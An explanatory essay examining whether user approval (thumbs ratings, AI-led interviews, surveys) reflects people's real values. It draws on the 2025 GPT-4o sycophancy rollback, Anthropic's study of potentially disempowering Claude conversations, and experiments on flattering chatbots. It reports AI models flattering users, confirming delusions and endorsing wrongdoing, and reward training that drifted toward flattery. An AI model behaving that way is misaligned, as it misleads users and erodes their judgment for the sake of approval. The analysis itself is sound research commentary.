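Users who rely on an assistant depend on the company that provides it, which can change or withdraw the model at any time. But the company doesn't punish anyone for a thumbs-down, so these users have little reason to misreport their opinions. Their dependence is more likely to affect what they enjoy or how readily they notice a bad answer. They may give an answer a sincere thumbs-up and still judge it differently a week later.

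### An update that trial users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made changes to memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

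A small increase in the weight of the thumbs signal may be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. If the weight rises to 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though both signals' scores are unchanged.

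OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

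OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version agreed with people's doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and its own checks that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Users' feedback therefore supported the update before its release, then helped to get it withdrawn within days. A likely reason is that a single flattering answer is pleasant, but a long run of them becomes grating or alarming. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But neither account gives the results of the A/B tests or describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders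 cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that no other model was as good for daily tasks or for help with personal problems, because GPT-4o talked in a way they liked, responded to their feelings and behaved consistently. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move "key use cases" such as creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

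On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users planned protests at its San Francisco headquarters. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of broken promises and short notice. Other users started building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. This was possible because OpenAI still offered the model to software developers. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that the protesters' earlier feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it also removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

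The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. If OpenAI counted everyone who uses ChatGPT, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only subscribers had access to it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

Organising a protest takes far more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so these users clearly wanted GPT-4o very much. Their reasons are less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style, so some users may have been defending the quality OpenAI had tried to reduce. Others had working routines that the change would break, and would have objected to losing any model they knew well.

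### Conversations that could mislead the user

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot's influence might harm people's judgment. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

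A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead. One Claude model screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. The researchers worked from these ratings and from model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations, and none of them read the users' conversations.

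| What the AI could distort | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user says that she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

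Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 of them daily. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

In most of these conversations, users asked for the kind of response they received. They asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I say", and they rarely objected to the replies. Some sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had written them. When a conversation involved the user's beliefs, Claude more often endorsed what the user already suspected than made something up.

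The measurements are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation as mild would meet that standard for all but the severe ones. Most of the researchers' work was also about potential rather than outcomes, and a person who asks Claude to draft a difficult message may be happy with it afterwards.

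### What users approved of

Claude users can also click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same severity ratings to 563,612 interactions that users had judged this way between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions all had higher approval rates. The difference can't be more than about 20 points because the baseline is so high, but the researchers had reason to expect lower approval, since users who found these answers unwelcome should have marked them down.

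Part of the difference may come from timing. The flagged interactions became more common during 2025, especially after May, and overall approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Flagged interactions were therefore more likely to come from months when overall approval was higher. No month's rate was above 83.7%, so timing could explain at most about four points. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so the choice of topic is unlikely to explain the result.

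Approval was well below the baseline when there were signs that the harm had happened, that is, when users appeared to have adopted a value judgment or taken an action that was not really theirs. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Using these ratings as evidence that people's later judgment differs from their first one is partly circular, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

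Regret was also rare in the December conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of them, which is equal to about 1 in 50 of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to reopen the chat and say so.

Users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it were an exception and still rated their conversations above the baseline. Most of them continued to express the belief. If surveyed later, these users would report being satisfied, just as a widow might report being satisfied with her health after years of hardship had lowered her expectations.

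### Experiments on flattering answers

Users choose what to discuss with Claude and how to put it, so researchers need experiments, not just users' ratings, to show whether flattery itself raises approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong.

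Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. According to the 2025 preprint of the study, they also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

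The critical chatbot was instructed to regard the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compares flattery with condemnation and can't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Surprisingly, the flattering version scored only 9% higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants may have given both chatbots credit for being fluent and attentive, or some may have valued the criticism.

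Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way. They may have approved of it because they mistook its support for an impartial verdict. If so, their ratings are weak evidence of what they would have wanted had they known it was flattering them.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood than those with the neutral one and found the conversations more helpful. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against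 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ.

The drop in satisfaction is small. A typical person in the sycophantic group would have been more satisfied than about 42% of the neutral group, compared with 50% if there had been no effect. The researchers had listed the measure in advance as exploratory, and they chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Even so, a rating at the end of a chat would not show this drop, because people were pleased at that moment.

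In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabeled, and chose which one they would like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. But a different group, asked what they wanted from an AI when they needed advice, placed much less importance on emotional support and validation from an AI than from someone close to them. Choosing the sycophantic version might have been a lapse, or people might have discovered by trying it that a machine could give them something they valued.

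Using a chatbot repeatedly may improve people's opinion of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants, the chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in or on their earlier conversations, while for others it had no information about them. Repeated use, more than personalisation, changed how competent, useful and close to them the chatbot seemed. A regular user's high rating may therefore partly reflect familiarity. Participants may also have learned to get better answers, which would justify a higher rating.

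### The few who click

Participants in these experiments had to give an opinion, but ordinary users can ignore the rating buttons, and nearly all do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), 3.5% of 11,699 chatbot answers received either rating.

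If satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to rate an answer, the ratings will misrepresent how many users were satisfied, even when every rating is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people get a frank answer, another 1,000 get a flattering one, and 600 in each group are satisfied. Satisfied people who were flattered feel warmer towards the chatbot and have a 6% chance of rating the answer, while everyone else has a 3% chance. The frank answer gets 18 thumbs up and 12 down, which is 60% approval. The flattering answer gets 36 up and 12 down, which is 75%. A company that trained on these ratings would reward flattery even though both answers satisfied the same number of people.

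Anthropic says its feedback data probably over-represent conversations that users found either notably helpful or notably bad. The mix of users who give feedback may also have changed over the year, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that Claude itself became more disempowering.

Clicks can also reflect more than an answer's content. *Worth the Wait?* compares answers that unfolded on screen as the model wrote them with stored answers that appeared all at once. Among answers that received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the share of thumbs-up was 41 points lower for the stored ones, after adjusting for the week, the model and the prompt. Voters could also attach descriptions to answers. They were 23 points less likely to call the same text "complete" when it appeared all at once, though few people would say on reflection that arriving sooner makes an answer less complete.

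### Misled, or content to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for users' high ratings of potentially disempowering conversations. Users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't treat deference as bad in itself. Children defer to parents and patients to doctors, and an adult may reasonably want someone else to make a decision.

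One of the researchers' own examples supports the second explanation. They wrote test conversations and had Anthropic's *preference model*, its name for a reward model, score pairs of replies. In one conversation, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten by 1pm and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop work and eat. The other gives the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. They class the first as disempowering, yet it gives a hungry person sensible advice in the form requested. Most people would probably stand by that choice the next day.

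The second explanation is much harder to defend when the AI confirms a false belief. Someone who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her wants to know the truth, even if she hopes for a particular answer. If Claude wrongly says yes, her approval rests on false information, so by definition it doesn't show her values. Cheng and colleagues' participants were in a milder version of this position, because they mistook flattery for objectivity.

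On this evidence, users' momentary approval seems least reliable on questions of fact about their own lives and most reliable on small practical decisions. Requests for moral verdicts and for help with personal messages fall in between. Someone who has Claude write to her sister may want help with the wording, or may be avoiding a decision she would rather make herself. The expressions of regret show that some users are avoiding such decisions, but the data can't show how many.

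If approval often departs from users' values, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings teaches a model to give answers that people will later regret getting, and collecting more ratings will not help. A company could ask for ratings days later instead. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would revise its feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should catch regretted messages, but it would miss users who still hold false beliefs that an AI confirmed. The measure of satisfaction would also matter, because if the company counted return visits, people who couldn't manage without the product would appear to be the most satisfied.

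If many people want to defer, a company that trains its model to hand every decision back to the user is overruling them. It should let the model decide small matters when someone asks it to. But that preference still wouldn't justify training one model on everyone's pooled clicks, because users who want to be challenged would get the answers that deferential users prefer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and it has since added a choice of styles. This choice respects people who know what they want, but it does little for those who would pick the flattering style because it feels good, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did.

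A preference model trained on a wider range of human judgments seems to be less biased towards disempowering answers than raw clicks are. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts and used the preference model to pick the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little as the number of replies to choose from grew. In this test, the preference model therefore neither worsened nor corrected the problem, although Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

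Asking the same people at different times would help separate the two explanations. Before a conversation, a company could ask users whether they want the AI to take their side, challenge them or decide for them. It could collect the usual rating at the end, then ask again a week later, after telling them which style they had received. Someone who values deferring should give much the same answer each time, while someone who had mistaken flattery for an honest opinion should change her rating once she learns it was flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether such disclosure would change people's preferences.

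## Users interviewed by the company whose product they use

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that sells Claude, had a version of Claude interview users about what they wanted from AI as a whole. The interviews covered more than a thumbs-up, which shows only whether someone liked one answer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week.

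In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, which announced the study, Anthropic (2025) says it invited people through a pop-up inside Claude, shown to free and paid personal accounts that were at least two weeks old. The pop-up would have missed most people who had tried Claude and given up on it, just as landlords' surveys miss tenants who have moved out. It also missed people who use Claude only through an employer's account.

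One participant posted a transcript online as *Interview with Claude* (2025). Claude introduced itself as an AI interviewer from Anthropic, so participants knew who was asking, unlike many of Afrobarometer's respondents. It first asked what they had last used a chatbot for, then what they would have AI do if they could "wave a magic wand" and what larger hope lay behind that wish. It asked for a time when AI had felt like a step towards it, and only then asked whether AI might develop in ways that went against what they wanted or valued. A second participant's transcript, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, opens with the same questions in the same order.

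### What users hoped for and feared

Anthropic also used Claude to sort the answers. It put each person's main hope into one category but could record several concerns per person. People raised 2.3 concerns on average.

| Leading hopes | Share | Leading concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better work, with AI doing routine tasks | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
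| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Weaker thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Poor governance of AI | 14.7% |

Claude rated the attitude to AI in each transcript from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more, which Anthropic counted as positive. The share ranged from about 64% in Western Europe to 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic first wrote that 67% of "people" viewed AI positively, but corrected this a day later to say the figure described interviewees. The correction matters because people who dislike AI seldom have a Claude account.

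When Claude asked users whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes. Regular users could easily say yes, since a single helpful answer would be enough.

Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. It adds that asking about hopes first may have led them to dwell on the positive, and that they may have put less effort into the later question about concerns. *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, cites figures from the study's appendix that are consistent with this, with 97.6% giving a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. Anthropic excluded people who didn't answer the question about concerns from its analysis of concerns. If some of them had no concerns, the percentages for concerns are slightly too high.

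Many users criticised AI in their interviews with Claude. A quarter worried about unreliability, and 10.8%, or more than 7,000 people, worried that AI was too agreeable or encouraged delusions. One American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family and "should have been more critical of me". Although Claude had asked how AI might develop rather than what was wrong with it now, 29% of interviewees described unreliability they had seen themselves. Some of these complaints were about rival products, whose names Anthropic removed.

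So much criticism is good evidence that many users felt free to speak, and they had little reason to hide their opinions. Anthropic says that it may keep the December interviews for up to five years, but that its researchers see the answers separately from the user's ID. Its safety team can review any session flagged for breaking the rules on use, so someone might still hide a prohibited use of Claude. Some users may instead have exaggerated their complaints. The 11.7% who complained that AI was too restricted, for example, had a reason to make that problem sound serious if they wanted Claude to refuse fewer requests.

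### An interviewer that suggests answers

The participant who posted the transcript was a visual effects artist with ADHD who wanted AI to handle reminders and shopping. Claude replied that the deeper goal seemed to be "to free up mental bandwidth" and asked whether that was right, and the artist said, "Yeah."

Anthropic reports that many people first talked about productivity but, when Claude asked why it mattered to them, said they wanted more time with their families or a better life outside work. Some had probably wanted that all along. Others may have accepted a purpose that Claude suggested, or chosen one that sounded better than getting more done.

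Other researchers have found that people tend to go along with a chatbot's reading of their answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), 1,800 people took a web survey in which chatbots asked follow-up questions and sorted the replies into categories on the spot. The chatbots got fuller answers, but respondents sometimes accepted a category that didn't fit, which slightly raised the number of wrong classifications.

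Claude did ask some careful questions. The artist's example of AI's help was a story about starting a job on a remote computer, so Claude asked what part AI had played. The artist explained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found the right file and started the job. But Claude then asked what made AI "particularly good" for this, which assumed it was. The artist still described losing work to AI video tools, and ended by telling Anthropic's staff that they "don't know everything".

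An interview may also change the opinion it is meant to record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs. The researchers randomly assigned some to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions and others to an ordinary survey. The chatbot obtained more information, but Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) warn in a draft that such interviews may have unintended effects on the measurement of political attitudes. If someone's view shifts as she explains it, her last answer may be closer to her values because she has reflected on it, or it may be closer to whatever the follow-up questions implied.

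Anthropic also used Claude to rate what people told Claude. If Claude rated mixed feelings about AI as mildly positive, the 67% figure is too high even if every user was candid. People, or another company's model, could check this by rating a sample of the same transcripts.

### Whether people are franker with a machine

*What do you want from AI?* reports that Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how candid people were, and partly credited the AI interviewer, since people risk little socially by admitting a weakness to a machine. A reader who had run large surveys inside other products disagreed in a comment, saying that simple open questions had produced intensely personal answers there too, without any conversation.

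People seem to admit some embarrassing behaviour more readily to machines. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, an experiment published in 2015, respondents reported more undesirable behaviour to automated interviewers than to human ones, and more by text than by voice. The difference between automated and human interviewers was clear on only some questions, including how often people drank and how often they attended religious services.

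Later results are mixed. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* compared a chatbot with a human on a computer and a human face to face. Before adjusting for age and gender, the researchers found no significant differences in how much people disclosed. But most people who chatted with the human on a computer thought they were probably talking to a machine, so that comparison is weak evidence of how much people disclose when they know they are talking to a human. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI interviewers, cites a study in which a more conversational chatbot drew out more personal information but also slightly more social desirability bias. A chatbot that seems more human may bring back some of the wish to impress.

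Frankness also includes being willing to refuse. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared an AI with trained but non-expert human interviewers in short text chats. People interviewed by the AI kept to the point as well as those interviewed by humans, but they skipped more questions. The researchers suggest that declining may feel less rude when the interviewer is a machine, or that the AI's repeated follow-ups became tiresome.

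Most of this research is about embarrassment, but a Claude user might also be polite about AI because an AI is asking. In a well-known 1990s experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* repeated the experiment and found no such politeness. The 2026 paper *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that people still treat chatbots socially because they are newer and give stronger social cues than desktop computers.

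Before the large study, Anthropic tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking sites. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7, and about 11 people said they wouldn't recommend the format. Ratings this close to unanimous are hard to take at face value when they come from crowdworkers giving feedback to a client. Anthropic also warns that people might have answered differently because they knew an AI was interviewing them about AI.

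The trial also allows a rough check of people's answers against usage records. When asked how they used AI, 65% said it mainly helped with work they did themselves, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks were of the first kind and 49% of the second. The gap may arise because the records cover different people, or because users rework Claude's output after the chat ends. But 69% of the general sample mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, which would give them a reason to play down how much it did for them.

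### The same subjects in a national survey

Anthropic also had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and published the results as the first *Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov recruited the respondents from its own panel, so they included people who never use AI. Respondents chose their answers from fixed lists.

In this survey 64% were worried about job loss, compared with 22% who raised jobs or the economy in the Claude interviews. The survey used a list, which reminds people of worries they wouldn't have brought up, so these figures don't show that the public is three times as worried as Claude users. If 64% of Claude users would have ticked job loss on a list but only a third of them mentioned it unprompted, the interviews would have recorded 21%. The survey also counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried",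 the second-lowest point on a five-point scale.

The hopes are also hard to compare. Curing diseases came top of the survey, with 48% naming it among their three main hopes for AI. In the interviews, only 9.4% had a main hope in the category of solving society's problems, which included curing disease. But survey respondents picked three hopes from a list of 17, so random choices would have given each one about 18%. An interviewee who wanted both a cure for cancer and shorter working hours counted towards only one category.

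Comparing groups within the survey avoids these problems, because everyone saw the same lists.

| Comparison within the survey | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about job loss: daily users at work, then non-users | 54% | 70% |
| Would find losing AI significantly disruptive: people unworried about dependence on it, then worried people | about a third | about a fifth |
| Want government involved in AI: heaviest users, then all Americans | 74% | 71% |

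The heaviest users are the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. About 2,700 of them took part, so the margin of error is roughly two points. The three-point difference in the last row may be real but is small.

### Selection, experience and dependence

People who take up AI early may have been less worried about it to begin with. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users call themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. If 46% of early adopters and 70% of everyone else worried about job loss, however much they used AI, then 54% of a group that was two-thirds early adopters would worry, compared with 70% of a group with none. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole gap in the first row. Education doesn't explain the gap, because the heaviest users are more often college-educated and worry about job loss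 rises with education.

Anthropic suggests that using AI might also calm people, by teaching them to work with it or showing them its limits. The Claude interviews are evidence against a simple version of this idea. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people whose work had sped up most were more likely than those with smaller gains to say that AI threatened their own jobs. People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried, including writers and artists who found it too rigid to help but feared losing work to it. Claude inferred both the speed and the worry from remarks people happened to make, so these results are less reliable than answers to direct questions.

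The third possibility is that relying on AI makes people play down its risks. If someone can't easily give up a tool, it is more comfortable to believe that the tool is harmless. The second row of the table fits this. Since 56% of Americans are worried about dependence and 44% aren't, about 11% of the population is worried and would find losing AI disruptive, while about 15% would find it disruptive but isn't worried. So more than half of the people who seem to depend on AI say that dependence doesn't worry them.

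Anthropic concludes instead that dependence is so far mostly something people fear in advance. But worried people may find AI easy to give up because their worry has kept them from relying on it. In that case, their low reliance doesn't show that the worry was mistaken. Relying on AI without worrying isn't necessarily an adaptive preference, either. Losing electricity would disrupt nearly everyone, yet few people think they are wrong to rely on it.

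In the interviews, people who valued AI's emotional support were about three times as likely as average to fear becoming dependent on it, which suggests that some users notice the risk as they come to rely on AI. Talkativeness explains part of this, because people who say more mention more benefits and more harms. Suppose half the interviewees are talkative and mention each of two unrelated topics 20% of the time, while the rest mention each 4% of the time. People who mention one topic will then be about 1.4 times as likely as average to mention the other, which is well below the threefold difference in the interviews.

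The heaviest users were no keener than others to keep the government out of AI, as we would expect them to be if dependence had brought them round to the companies' interests. Their views on eight areas of regulation, such as privacy and child safety, were almost the same as everyone else's. However, the main question asked about government involvement in both developing and regulating AI, so someone who wanted public money for AI could say yes. The heaviest users also trusted AI companies more than other people did and were much less inclined to slow AI down. Either selection or dependence could explain both differences.

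Following the same people over time would help separate the explanations. If users' worries fell only after they came to rely on AI, selection could not explain the drop. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may compare one person's answers across several studies and combine answers with summaries of how people use Claude. This would make such research possible, but it also makes answers easier to trace. Users who know that may be less frank about relying on Claude.

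### Who writes the options and who decides

Anthropic had already tried giving the public more say over the questions. In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to draft principles for a chatbot's behaviour. A survey company recruited about 1,000 Americans, who voted on proposed principles through Polis, an online platform for finding points of agreement. The organisers wrote the first 21, and participants added more than 1,100.

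| | Claude interviews | YouGov survey | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recruited people | Anthropic, from its users | YouGov, from its panel | A survey company |
| Where the options came from | Open answers, which Claude sorted afterwards | Fixed lists | Mostly the participants |
| Who decided what to use | Anthropic | Anthropic | The organisers, then Anthropic |

Recruiting from outside removed most of the dependence, because few Americans relied on Claude in 2023. Letting people write their own statements also partly answered Robertson and Salehi's complaint that San Francisco parents could rank only the schools the city already offered. But the organisers removed some statements, merged others and reworded the most widely supported ones so that Anthropic could train a model on them. About half of the resulting principles matched ideas in Anthropic's own. Anthropic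 used the full set only for an experimental model, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3.

The interviews give users less control. Anthropic says what it learns from them helps shape how it builds Claude, but users cannot tell whether a particular complaint made any difference. In 2026, Anthropic also let three outside institutions design their own studies of how people use Claude. According to Anthropic, the institutions could choose the questions but received summaries and counts instead of the conversations.

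The YouGov survey also asked whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts were trusted by 43% of respondents and AI companies by 15%, the lowest share for any institution on the list.
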